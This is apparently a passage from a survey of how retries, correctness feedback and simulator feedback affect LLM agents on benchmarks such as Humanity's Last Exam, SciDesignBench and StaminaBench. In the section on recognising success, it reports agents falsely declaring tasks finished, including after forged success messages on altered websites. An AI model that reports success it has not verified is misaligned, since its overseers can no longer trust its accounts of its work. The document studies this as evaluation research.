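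## Repeated submissions with and without correctness feedback

METR's tests allow one scored submission per run. The simplest change to that rule is to let the agent submit again. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether language models can make good use of another attempt when nobody tells them the last one was wrong.

### The dispute over self-correction

Two papers from March 2023 reported that models could improve their own work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The gains were large on tasks such as writing a more engaging reply or fitting as many as 30 given concepts into a sentence, but were only 0 to 0.2 points on school maths problems. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its maths answers was that everything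 looked good, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths rose to more than 5 points.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that failed a task wrote a note on what had gone wrong, then began a new run (not a retry) with the note in memory. The researchers tested it on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when the agent had to look up the facts, and from 68% to 80% when it had the relevant text. However, a program told the agent whether each answer matched the reference answer, and the agent tried again only on questions it had got wrong.

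For programming tasks, the *Reflexion* agent wrote its own tests instead. This raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on one set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on another. The agent's tests were less reliable on the second set, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the first. On 50 hard problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt, 68% with tests and notes, and 52% with notes but no tests. Without tests, it couldn't tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some that worked.

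Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the gains in reasoning reported for self-correction came from outside information about which answers were right. They asked models to review and revise their answers up to twice. In one condition, they stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the reference answer. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

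| Model and test | First answer | Stopped when right | Two unaided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Huang and colleagues had two further objections to earlier work. The first was that self-correction uses several model calls, so it should be compared with another method that uses as many. When copies of a model debated maths problems, they scored 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The second objection was that some first prompts had left out part of the task. In the *Self-Refine* test with the list of concepts, the original first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. With a prompt that did, the model scored 81.8% at the first attempt, and self-correction then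 lowered the score to 75.1%.

Correctness feedback makes a model try again after a wrong answer and keeps it from replacing a right one. The 2023 comparison didn't separate these two effects. It also used short questions, at most two revisions, and models without tools for checking their work, so it left open whether an agent that can run code and submit many times needs to be told when it is wrong.

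### Repairs and damage

More recent work on revision without feedback counts the answers that a second attempt repairs and those it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and expressed the net effect in one formula:

gain = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose r is 40% and d is 5%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 percentage points. A model that starts at 90% loses half a point, because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil.

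Revision can correct many wrong answers and spoil many right ones in the same test. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44, which raised its accuracy from about 17% to 43%. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers but spoiled 159. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on those reading questions and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. All five prompts compared on the reading questions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. When prompts pushed models harder to change their answers, the models spoiled more answers than they corrected.

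Self-correction works better where a model can easily check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini Pro. One task, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, is hard to solve but easy to check. A second attempt at this task removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. The gains were much smaller for most models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Pooled across the models, revision still helped on every benchmark, so the blunt conclusion of 2023 no longer holds. But the models had no tools and revised each answer only once.

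### Six models, two messages

McFadyen and colleagues ran the larger experiment in June 2026, on tasks that can take an agent millions of tokens. They tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all at high reasoning effort and in the same harness, a plain ReAct loop.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per run | Tools | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 command-line tasks | 10 million | Command line, Python | Hidden tests |
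| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software-engineering tasks | 30 million | Command line, Python | Hidden tests |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level maths problems | 10 million | Command line, Python | A program checks the answer |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 10 million | None | GPT-4o-mini applies criteria written by doctors |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 questions | 5 million | None | GPT-4o-mini compares the answer with a reference |

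Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions, nearly 24,000 runs in total. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with many submissions could try every option.

A run could include up to 999 submissions. After each one, agents with feedback learned whether their answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), while agents without feedback learned only that it had been saved. If the run continued, the agent was prompted to consider whether its approach was likely to be correct, and then to refine its answer or try something substantially different. Agents without feedback got this prompt after both right and wrong answers, so it didn't reveal whether an answer was correct. However, it encouraged them to reconsider right answers, the kind of pressure that did harm in Zhang's tests.

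Long runs can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model.

A "repetition guard" ended the run when GPT-4o-mini judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. It normally compared only submissions the agent made without using a tool in between, but on FrontierMath it compared them even when the agent had done calculations between them.

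### Gains from further submissions

The next table shows how far the success rate rose from the first submission to its peak, in percentage points averaged over the six models. The last two columns give the number of submissions needed to reach 90% of this gain.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Without feedback | With feedback | Submissions for 90% of gain, without feedback | Submissions for 90% of gain, with feedback |
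|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |

HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this analysis an answer counted as a success if it earned at least 38% of the points, the median of the runs' best scores.

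Correctness feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was about 50% larger with feedback than without it, partly because the runs with feedback started lower. The published figures imply that about 53% of first submissions were correct in runs with feedback, compared with roughly 56% in runs without. This difference must be due to chance, because the first submission comes before any feedback. The two groups ended at about 66% and 64%, respectively.

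Humanity's Last Exam shows the largest gain partly because agents failed more often there on their first submission. About 24% of first submissions were right, compared with about 53% on SWE-Bench Pro. On both benchmarks, agents with feedback went on to solve about a third of the tasks they had first got wrong. Without feedback, they solved about 27% of those tasks on SWE-Bench Pro but only 12% on Humanity's Last Exam. A coding agent can find many of its own mistakes by running the program, but for an agent answering exam questions without tools, being told that its answer is wrong is the only new evidence it gets.

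HealthBench fits this explanation less well. Its agents had no tools either, yet learning their scores made no significant difference, possibly because a total score gives little help in deciding what to change in a long piece of medical advice. On an exam question with a short answer, by contrast, rejecting one candidate leaves fewer to consider.

Feedback did not generally help agents reach the right answer in fewer submissions. Among successful runs on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, those with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without. McFadyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that feedback keeps some agents working when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer, and that these agents' late successes raise the average number of submissions.

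### Why runs ended

Most agents stopped producing new answers long before they ran out of tokens. Without feedback, the repetition guard ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath, 92% on SWE-Bench Pro and 100% on HealthBench. Terminal-Bench was the exception: 34% of runs used up the token budget. These figures include runs in which the agent kept repeating a correct answer because it had no way to know it could stop.

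The guard also ended many of the runs that had feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, 69% of these runs succeeded and 31% ended in repetition, so almost none reached the token limit. The guard acted there only if the agent had used no tools between submissions, so in nearly every failed run the agent submitted unchanged files at least three times in a row, even though the harness had rejected them twice. More tokens would have helped these agents little in this harness. They resemble the poem-writing agents that said they had run out of useful ideas when their harness wouldn't let them stop.

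On Humanity's Last Exam, 46% of runs with feedback ended with a repeated answer that the harness had marked wrong. A few of those answers may have been right. To check the grading, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade a sample of 2,374 submissions. Where these two agreed, the original grader, GPT-4o-mini, had rejected 22 of 184 correct answers and accepted one of 2,186 wrong ones. Nearly all the disagreements came from three of the 20 questions in the sample, so an agent that repeated its answer to one of those questions could have been right. Because the grader so rarely accepted wrong answers, repeated submission didn't raise scores by giving agents more chances to have one accepted.

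### The evaluator selects the answer

The gains without feedback depend on how runs are scored. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any submission was right, and on HealthBench they used the best score, so a further submission could raise the result but never lower it. A run still counts as solved if the agent replaces a right second answer with a wrong third one, even though the agent never learns which answer was right.

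Huang and colleagues scored the model's final answer instead, so their unaided models lost credit for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. The two experiments can therefore report a gain and a loss from the same behaviour. In the counts that Stav and colleagues published for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 34.2% correctly at first. When it revised its answers, it corrected 10.6% of the total and spoiled 9.3%, so its final accuracy was 35.4%. It would have scored 44.7% if either answer had been enough. DeepSeek V3.1 started at 13.5% and finished at 20.0%, but would have scored 28.5% if either answer had been enough. Some of the corrections must be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, but changing the scoring rule alone raises Gemini's gain from about 1 point to more than 10.

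In the no-feedback condition, the agent was thus not told whether its answers were correct, but the scoring still used that information. The score measures whether the agent produces a right answer at some point in the run. A user who receives a dozen different answers to an exam question, with no sign of which is right, gets much less from the run than its score suggests.

McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that reached a correct solution kept it. This can only apply to the last submission, since the first was correct much less often than the best. A user could therefore expect the 12.7-point gain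 reported for SWE-Bench Pro without feedback. On the other benchmarks, some of the reported gain would be lost, but the researchers don't report how much.

Part of the apparent decline on HealthBench may come from the grading. The average difference between GPT-4o-mini's scores there and those of the two stronger models was almost zero, but individual scores were often more than 20 percentage points too high or too low. Taking the best of several scores favors those that are too high, so these errors don't cancel out as they do in an average. Some of the 14-point gain could therefore be noise, as could some of the drop from the best submission to the last. Answers to the same question partly shared the same errors, which would make this effect smaller.

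An obvious remedy is to have another model choose among the submissions, without access to the hidden tests. If it chose well, the user would receive a correct answer whenever the run produced one. A small pilot suggested that this could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks, but the pilot is described in a footnote with no numbers, so it is only a reason to run the full experiment.

### Finding an answer and knowing that it is right

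The benefit of a selector, or of an agent's own review, depends on how well models recognise success, and the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Reviewing the finished work didn't reliably help. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates, which suggests that a selector should look for reasons to reject an answer.

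*EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, found that all eight models judged their success more accurately after the task than before it, though they still generally overestimated how much they had completed. Judging progress became harder as a task went on, because the agent had to check that its new actions had worked and that its earlier results were still in place. A coding agent that revises its work has the same problem, since a fix in one place can break something elsewhere.

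Agents can also accept false evidence of success. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites to create obstacles for agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared success in 99–100% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared success in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had failed too, so an agent that declares success less often isn't necessarily right more often when it does. The researchers designed these tasks to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary browsing.

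Overconfidence matters less when the work itself exposes the error. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's own summary of this research, reports that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. The 2023 *Reflexion* results on programming also suggested this.

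An evaluator's verdict is therefore realistic only where users could supply one themselves. A programmer with a complete set of tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can easily give an agent the same verdict. Someone who asks a difficult factual question usually can't, because they would need to know the answer already. That user can't get the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, and gets even the 9-point gain measured without feedback only if someone or something can pick out the right submission.

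### Newer models and retries

On some benchmarks, newer models gained less from further submissions. The trend was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, where the newer model had the smaller gain in 11 of the 15 pairs of models. With only six models, chance would produce a trend at least this strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The trend was weaker on Terminal-Bench and essentially absent on SWE-Bench Pro, while on HealthBench newer models gained somewhat more.

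McFadyen and colleagues attribute the decline to newer models solving more tasks at the first submission, which leaves fewer failures to repair. Under Zhang's formula, the decline occurs even if a model repairs the same share of its errors as before. The remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li showing that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose mistakes are more fundamental. Stav and colleagues, who also found small gains for Gemini Pro, suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, before they give a first answer.

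Gains in percentage points don't show which of these explanations is right. A better measure would be the share of initially failed tasks that each model later solves. A stable share would mean that the smaller gains reflect better first answers, while a falling share would mean that retries are becoming less effective at correcting the remaining errors. The finding applies only to retries, since newer models gained more than older ones from larger token budgets.

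The FrontierMath result is the least certain of the five. It uses only twelve problems, so each is worth more than 8 points, which is larger than the average gain of 6.4. The problems are also public, so newer models' training data may include some of them.

The experiment also had no condition in which agents could submit only once. Its baseline is the first of many possible submissions, and agents that expect more chances may submit sooner. If they did, the first scores were lower than a single-run evaluation would have given, and the gains from retrying look larger than they are. The conclusions are also limited to one simple harness. In a harness with an independent checker, the checker could return wrong answers to the agent before submission, so the evaluator's verdict would add less. It could also signal when to stop revising, which would preserve some of the right answers that agents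 in this experiment found and then replaced.

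## One, five and twenty rounds of simulator feedback in scientific design

In many design problems, a simulator can measure how far an answer missed its target, which gives an agent more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. SciDesignBench, a benchmark from March 2026, tests how much this feedback helps. It has 520 tasks in 14 domains, including drug dosing, chemical reactors, metal alloys and quantum circuits. Half the tasks require a new design and half require changes to an existing one.

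### One dosing task in three rounds

The model receives a list of targets and returns a design, such as a dose in milligrams and the hours between doses. A simulator calculates the design's effects, and the model then receives the target value, the achieved value, the percentage error and the word "pass" or "miss" for each target. A design passes an exact target if its result is within 20% of the target value. The model keeps the whole conversation and can revise its design until it meets every target or runs out of rounds. In coding-agent terms, each new round is a retry with diagnostic feedback.

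One published example involves a drug that the body clears quickly, with a half-life of about 1.1 hours. The targets are a total daily exposure of 139 mg·h/L (the area under the concentration-time curve) and a lowest concentration of 0.20 mg/L. The three proposals below are invented, and their readings come from standard formulas for repeated doses. Daily exposure, for instance, is 0.9 × daily dose / 25, because 90% of each dose reaches the blood and the body clears the drug from 25 litres of blood an hour.

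| Round | Proposal | Exposure (target 139) | Lowest concentration (target 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 mg every 6 hours | 86, or 38% too low: miss | 0.39, or 93% too high: miss |
| 2 | 1,930 mg every 12 hours | 139: pass | 0.03, or 86% too low: miss |
| 3 | 1,200 mg every 8 hours | 130, or 7% too low: pass | 0.22, or 9% too high: pass |

The first readings show that the patient needs more of the drug per day but longer gaps between doses. The second proposal gets the daily amount right but makes the gap too long, so the correct gap is between six and twelve hours. If the simulator had returned only "wrong" after each of the first two rounds, it would have hidden all of this, including that the second proposal was half right. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* that language models are especially good at improving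 a solution when the feedback indicates which way to move, as these readings do.

### Scores by number of rounds

All seven models have results for new designs in ten of the domains, with 20 tasks per domain. The table gives the average success rate in per cent. The last column is the net share of one-round failures that became successes by round twenty.

| Model | One round | Five rounds | Twenty rounds | Failures removed |
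|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 76.0 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 43.2 | 60.5 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 48 |

The benchmark developers' own figures show a larger gain from feedback than the rough doubling they describe. Every model more than doubled its score within five rounds, and after twenty rounds the scores were 2.4 to 4.3 times the one-round scores. Low one-round scores probably account for some of this gain. The prompt told models to return only the design, in at most 2,048 tokens, so they had little room to work through the formulas first. An agent that could run code might solve the dosing task on its first submission.

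The twenty-round averages agree with the results for individual domains, but some of the developers' comments do not. In one domain, the model chooses which reactions to switch off in a bacterium's metabolism. No model solved more than 20% of these tasks in one round, but in twenty rounds six of the seven models solved at least 95% and GPT-4o solved 80%. The developers nevertheless describe this domain as still difficult and uneven across models after long runs. They also write that even the most improved domains remain far from saturated, although several models reached 100% on reactors and heat exchangers.

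### Three short runs against one long run

Each model made three independent runs per task in the five-round test, with up to five rounds in each run, but only one run per task in the twenty-round test. According to the written protocol, a task counts as solved if any run solves it, which would make the five-round score a pass@3 and the twenty-round score a pass@1.

The published rates don't fit that rule. With 20 tasks in a domain, counting the best of three runs can only give multiples of 5%. The five-round rates include 96.7%, 91.7% and 36.7%, which correspond to 58, 55 and 22 successes in 60 runs. The developers must have averaged over all the runs, at least in these results. If so, the three runs made the five-round scores more precise but gave the models no extra chances, so restarts explain none of the gain over one round.

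Restarts could still help a lot in practice, because a designer with a simulator can tell which of three runs worked. If all the tasks within each domain were equally hard for Sonnet 4.5, counting a success in any of three runs would raise its five-round score from 66.5% to about 88%. The tasks come in four levels of difficulty, so the real figure must be lower. Three five-round runs, which use at most 15 rounds in total, would still beat one twenty-round run if that figure exceeded 69.5%. Finding out whether it does would require results for each task rather than averages.

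The developers suggest that in some domains a single long run gets trapped in a failing strategy, where a restart would have helped. Of the 70 combinations of model and domain, only six had a lower score with twenty rounds than with five. One was a difference of a single heat-exchanger task. The other five were all in drug dosing:

| Model | Dosing, five rounds | Dosing, twenty rounds |
|---|---|---|
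| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 50.0 |

A lack of restarts is a poor explanation for these drops, so the dosing results are not good evidence for restarts. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 60 of its five-round runs. A twenty-round run begins with the same five rounds and stops at the first success, so Sonnet 4.6 should have solved nearly every task there too. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also finished on exactly 50%, which means six of the seven models solved ten of the twenty tasks. Perhaps the other ten were impossible in the twenty-round test because the targets, the simulator or the scoring had changed.

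They also distort the comparison between five and twenty rounds. Without dosing, Sonnet 4.5 gains 8.5 points from the later rounds instead of 3.0, and Sonnet 4.6 gains 11.1 instead of 5.0. Most of the improvement still comes in the first five rounds.

Results from circuit design also support allowing more than five rounds. In *SABLE*, Li and Kim (2026) gave eleven models up to 15 rounds of simulator readings on two analog circuits, an oscillator and an amplifier. Seven models passed on the oscillator, but only two of them had done so by the fifth round. Four passed on the amplifier, only one of them by the fifth round. Li and Kim also report that DeepSeek V4 Flash failed when given five rounds and passed when given 15, but the 15-round test had a looser limit on one circuit property, and the model's successful design would have failed under the tighter limit. Each model had a single run per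 circuit, so chance could have affected some of these results.

### Why the leader changes

Sonnet 4.5 scores best with one round of simulator feedback, and Opus 4.6 scores best with twenty. After twenty rounds, Opus had solved 13 more of the 200 tasks than Sonnet, including five more quantum circuits. Between one round and twenty, Sonnet's score on quantum circuits barely improved, from 48% to 50%, while Opus's rose from 33% to 75%. The developers observe that models tend to make small adjustments and struggle to abandon a design that isn't working, and Sonnet's quantum results fit that description.

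Chance could explain either lead on its own. If the two models' results are treated as independent, Sonnet 4.5's one-round lead of 5.2 points is about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and Opus's twenty-round lead of 6.5 points is about 1.7 times. The evidence for a reversal is somewhat stronger, because Opus gained 11.7 points more than Sonnet 4.5 between the two tests, about 2.2 standard errors. But this pair stands out among 21 possible pairs of models, and at least one pair would probably show a sizeable reversal by chance. Comparing the two models task by task would be more precise, but still limited because each task has only one twenty-round run.

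The developers conclude more broadly that the use of long feedback is "orthogonal to zero-shot competence", meaning unrelated to how well a model does without any feedback. Their data support this in one sense, since the correlation across the seven models between the one-round score and the gain by round twenty is about −0.02. But because models with high and low one-round scores gained similar amounts, those that started higher still tended to finish higher (the correlation between one-round and twenty-round scores is 0.69). Seven models are too few to estimate either correlation well.

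The main example is also less clear than it looks. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started about one point apart and finished 11 points apart, a difference of 22 tasks. Fifteen of those tasks involved designing chemical reactors, where Gemini solved none in one round and 25% after twenty. When Gemini was given an existing reactor design to modify, it solved 52% in one round. It may have misunderstood what a reactor design should contain, a mistake that an example corrected but the simulator's readings did not. On networks of random chemical reactions, Gemini rose from 13% to 85%, the best result of any model.

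How well an agent uses feedback therefore seems to depend on the domain as well as the model. In Li and Kim's tests, results likewise split by domain. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on the oscillator in five rounds but failed on the amplifier after 15, while Sonnet 4.6 failed on the oscillator but passed on the amplifier. Rankings after one round are a poor basis for choosing a model for long design work, and rankings based on one kind of design may not be much better.

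### Readings or extra chances

A model with twenty rounds gets twenty attempts as well as nineteen sets of simulator readings, and SciDesignBench doesn't separate their effects. It has no condition in which the model is told only that a design is wrong, or in which it submits twenty designs without feedback. The developers did test random search, which tried 20 random valid designs per task and did far worse than the best models. Blind luck therefore doesn't explain the best models' results, but a model's own guesses are much better than random ones, so extra attempts could still help without feedback.

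*AnalogPortBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models adapt analog circuits to new manufacturing processes, compares repeated submissions with feedback to independent attempts. Its two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved over half of the feasible tasks with three submissions and simulator feedback, but only about a third when scored on the best of three independent attempts. Since both conditions allowed three attempts, the difference came from the feedback and the chance to build on earlier work.

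Coding may be different. In an experiment in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), details of failed tests did not help significantly more than blind retries or new runs, probably because a coding agent can often get such details by running its program.

Biologists have tested more directly whether models use the content of results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found that models did just as well when the labels on experimental results were shuffled. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The models had to find genes that change a given feature of a cell when switched off, testing 100 genes in each of ten rounds. Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 such genes with real results, 18.4 with shuffled results and 20.4 with no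 results. Sonnet 4.5 did not benefit significantly from the results, but it may have learned from them without being able to act on them. About 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the list it had to choose from, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) has since found that every language model it tested performed worse without the results.

### How much detail helps

More detailed feedback often helps, but not always. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten tries at each problem and compared the message "The answer is wrong!" with written explanations of the error. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than with the message alone. The model that wrote the explanations had access to the correct answer, so its explanations may have revealed part of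 the solution. A simulator can't reveal a solution this way, because it only measures the design it receives.

*AIChipBench* (2026) tested chip-design agents with three levels of feedback, using 384 runs at each level. When the agents saw only errors in the chip's output, 144 runs produced an acceptable design. The number rose to 208 when they also learned that the chip's internal state was wrong, and to 295 when they could see where it was wrong. Total working time was nearly equal across the three levels, so each accepted design took about half as long with the fullest feedback as with output errors alone.

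By contrast, *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found that a single number worked about as well as a full diagnostic report when Claude Opus 5 guided a search for better protein variants. On a normalised measure of how many of the best variants the search recovered, it scored 0.403 with the single number and 0.391 with the full report. On a harder version, with changes at positions in the protein that it had not seen before, the scores were 0.316 and 0.319. More detail also helped little in the Wainrib team's work, where a fuller description of each gene's effects raised the average from 29.3 discoveries to 31.4.

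Detailed feedback may help more when it shows the model what to change next. A chip designer who learns where a fault is can go straight to it, and a doctor who knows that a drug's trough level is too high can lengthen the gap between doses. A long report on a protein model's errors doesn't show as directly which variant to try next.

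## Retries after failed checks in long work sessions

A dosing task ends once the model finds a dose that works, but much real work goes on for longer. A programmer, for example, adds features to an application one after another, and each change builds on the code from earlier ones. Four benchmarks from 2026 test agents in sessions like this, where one run contains many tasks and a failed check after any of them can lead to a retry. Retries made some sessions more than ten times as long in one benchmark, and in the other three they succeeded on only a minority of the failed tasks.

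### A hundred changes to one server

In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents build a web server and then change it up to 100 times. The server stores records, such as a coffee company's batches and subscriptions, which other programs read or edit by sending requests. To follow one published message, the agent has to add a field for how customers want their coffee ground, rename another, allow longer country names, record the last shipment date and report the number of batches.

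The test software keeps a formal description of the server the agent should have built by each point, including its record types, their fields and the limits on each field. In the main experiments, a language model picked about five changes at a time from a fixed list. The software checked that the changes were valid, updated the description and generated tests from it. These tests send requests to the agent's server and check the replies, so they work however the agent wrote its code. Long coding sessions are hard to score because tests written for one reference program often stop working when an agent's program develops differently. The suite starts with 20 to 30 tests and grows to more than 100 by the 20th or 30th change.

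The agent must pass every test before it gets the next message. Without retries, the first failure ends the session. The score is the number of user turns passed, up to 101 including the first version of the server. Each figure in the table is an average over 20 sessions without retries.

| Model | OpenCode | Mini-SWE | OpenHands | Model maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 1.8 | none |
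| Kimi K2.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | none |

A seventh model, Qwen3.5-122B, passed between 1.1 and 3.2 user turns, depending on the harness. All seven models are open-weight. Sobal and colleagues left out closed models because they estimated that testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single harness would cost about $13,600. The results may therefore not apply to the strongest agents of 2026.

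Most of the early failures were small. In a typical case, the server accepted an empty value in a required field, although the instructions ruled this out and the agent could reread them at any time. The instructions were meant to contain everything the agent needed, but they require error code 409 when the conditions for an action are not met, while the paper's description of the tests gives 400. If the tests require 400, an agent that follows the instructions will fail until feedback reveals that code. This can explain only a small part of the results, since most first failures had other causes.

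### From five user turns to fifty-seven

With two retries per user turn, all 26 combinations of model and harness improved significantly. After a failure, the agent saw the failed tests, the server's replies and the expected results. Sobal and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent learned only that something was wrong. The table shows the results for GLM-5 in OpenCode.

| Condition | User turns passed | User turns that ended in failure |
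|---|---|---|
| No retries | 4.5 | 18% |
| Two retries, told only that something failed | 10.7 | at most 9% |
| Two retries with full failure messages | 57.0 | at most 2% |

The last column is calculated from the averages. Without retries, 20 sessions contained about 90 passed user turns and 20 failures, so about 18% of user turns failed. With full messages, there were about 1,140 passes and at most 20 failures. Retries without details cut the failure rate by about half, and retries with details cut it by about nine-tenths. As in the fifty-step example, a session can last many times longer when the failure rate falls this far.

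Qwen3.5-122B gained even more from detailed feedback, going from 2.8 user turns with minimal feedback to 39.4 with detailed feedback. Sobal and colleagues report that detailed feedback improves results 6 to 12 times over minimal feedback, but the improvement in their figures is about 5 times for GLM-5 and 14 times for Qwen3.5-122B.

These results differ from the coding experiment in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, where retries with details of failed tests did little better than blind retries. The agents in StaminaBench could also run their programs and write their own tests. But an agent that has misread or forgotten a rule will probably write a test with the same mistake, and the test will pass. A message that the server accepted an empty roast level when it should have rejected it corrects the misunderstanding, and the repair may take a single line.

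Some agents failed even with this help. Devstral Small 2 required an activity to be "walk", "play", "feed" or "groom", although the specification allowed any text. The failure messages quoted the server's error about this rule, yet the agent kept the rule through 11 submissions.

For the three stronger models, most of the benefit came within the first five submissions per user turn. When agents were allowed up to 11 submissions, faults in the harness became more prominent. OpenHands raises an error if the agent sends the same message four times in a row, and the error then made every later request fail. This ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 sessions. Other agents tried to restart their server with a command so broad that it shut them down too.

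A harness that does well without retries may do badly with them. Without retries, GLM-5 passed slightly more user turns in Mini-SWE than in OpenCode, but with two retries it scored 15.1 in Mini-SWE and 57.0 in OpenCode. Qwen3.5-122B was much less sensitive to the choice of harness, scoring 33.1 in Mini-SWE and 39.4 in OpenCode. Using the model maker's own harness did not reliably help. Both Qwen models did significantly worse in QwenCode than in OpenCode.

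### A gate between the steps of an analysis

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) applied a similar check to biological data analysis. It has 97 tasks built from published studies and divided into 662 subtasks, which the agent receives one at a time in a single session. In one task, about a rare type of kidney cell, the agent first lists the genes that distinguish the cell from similar ones, then traces how certain genes change as it develops and identifies the proteins that control the change. The experiment covered 14 combinations of 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three harnesses.

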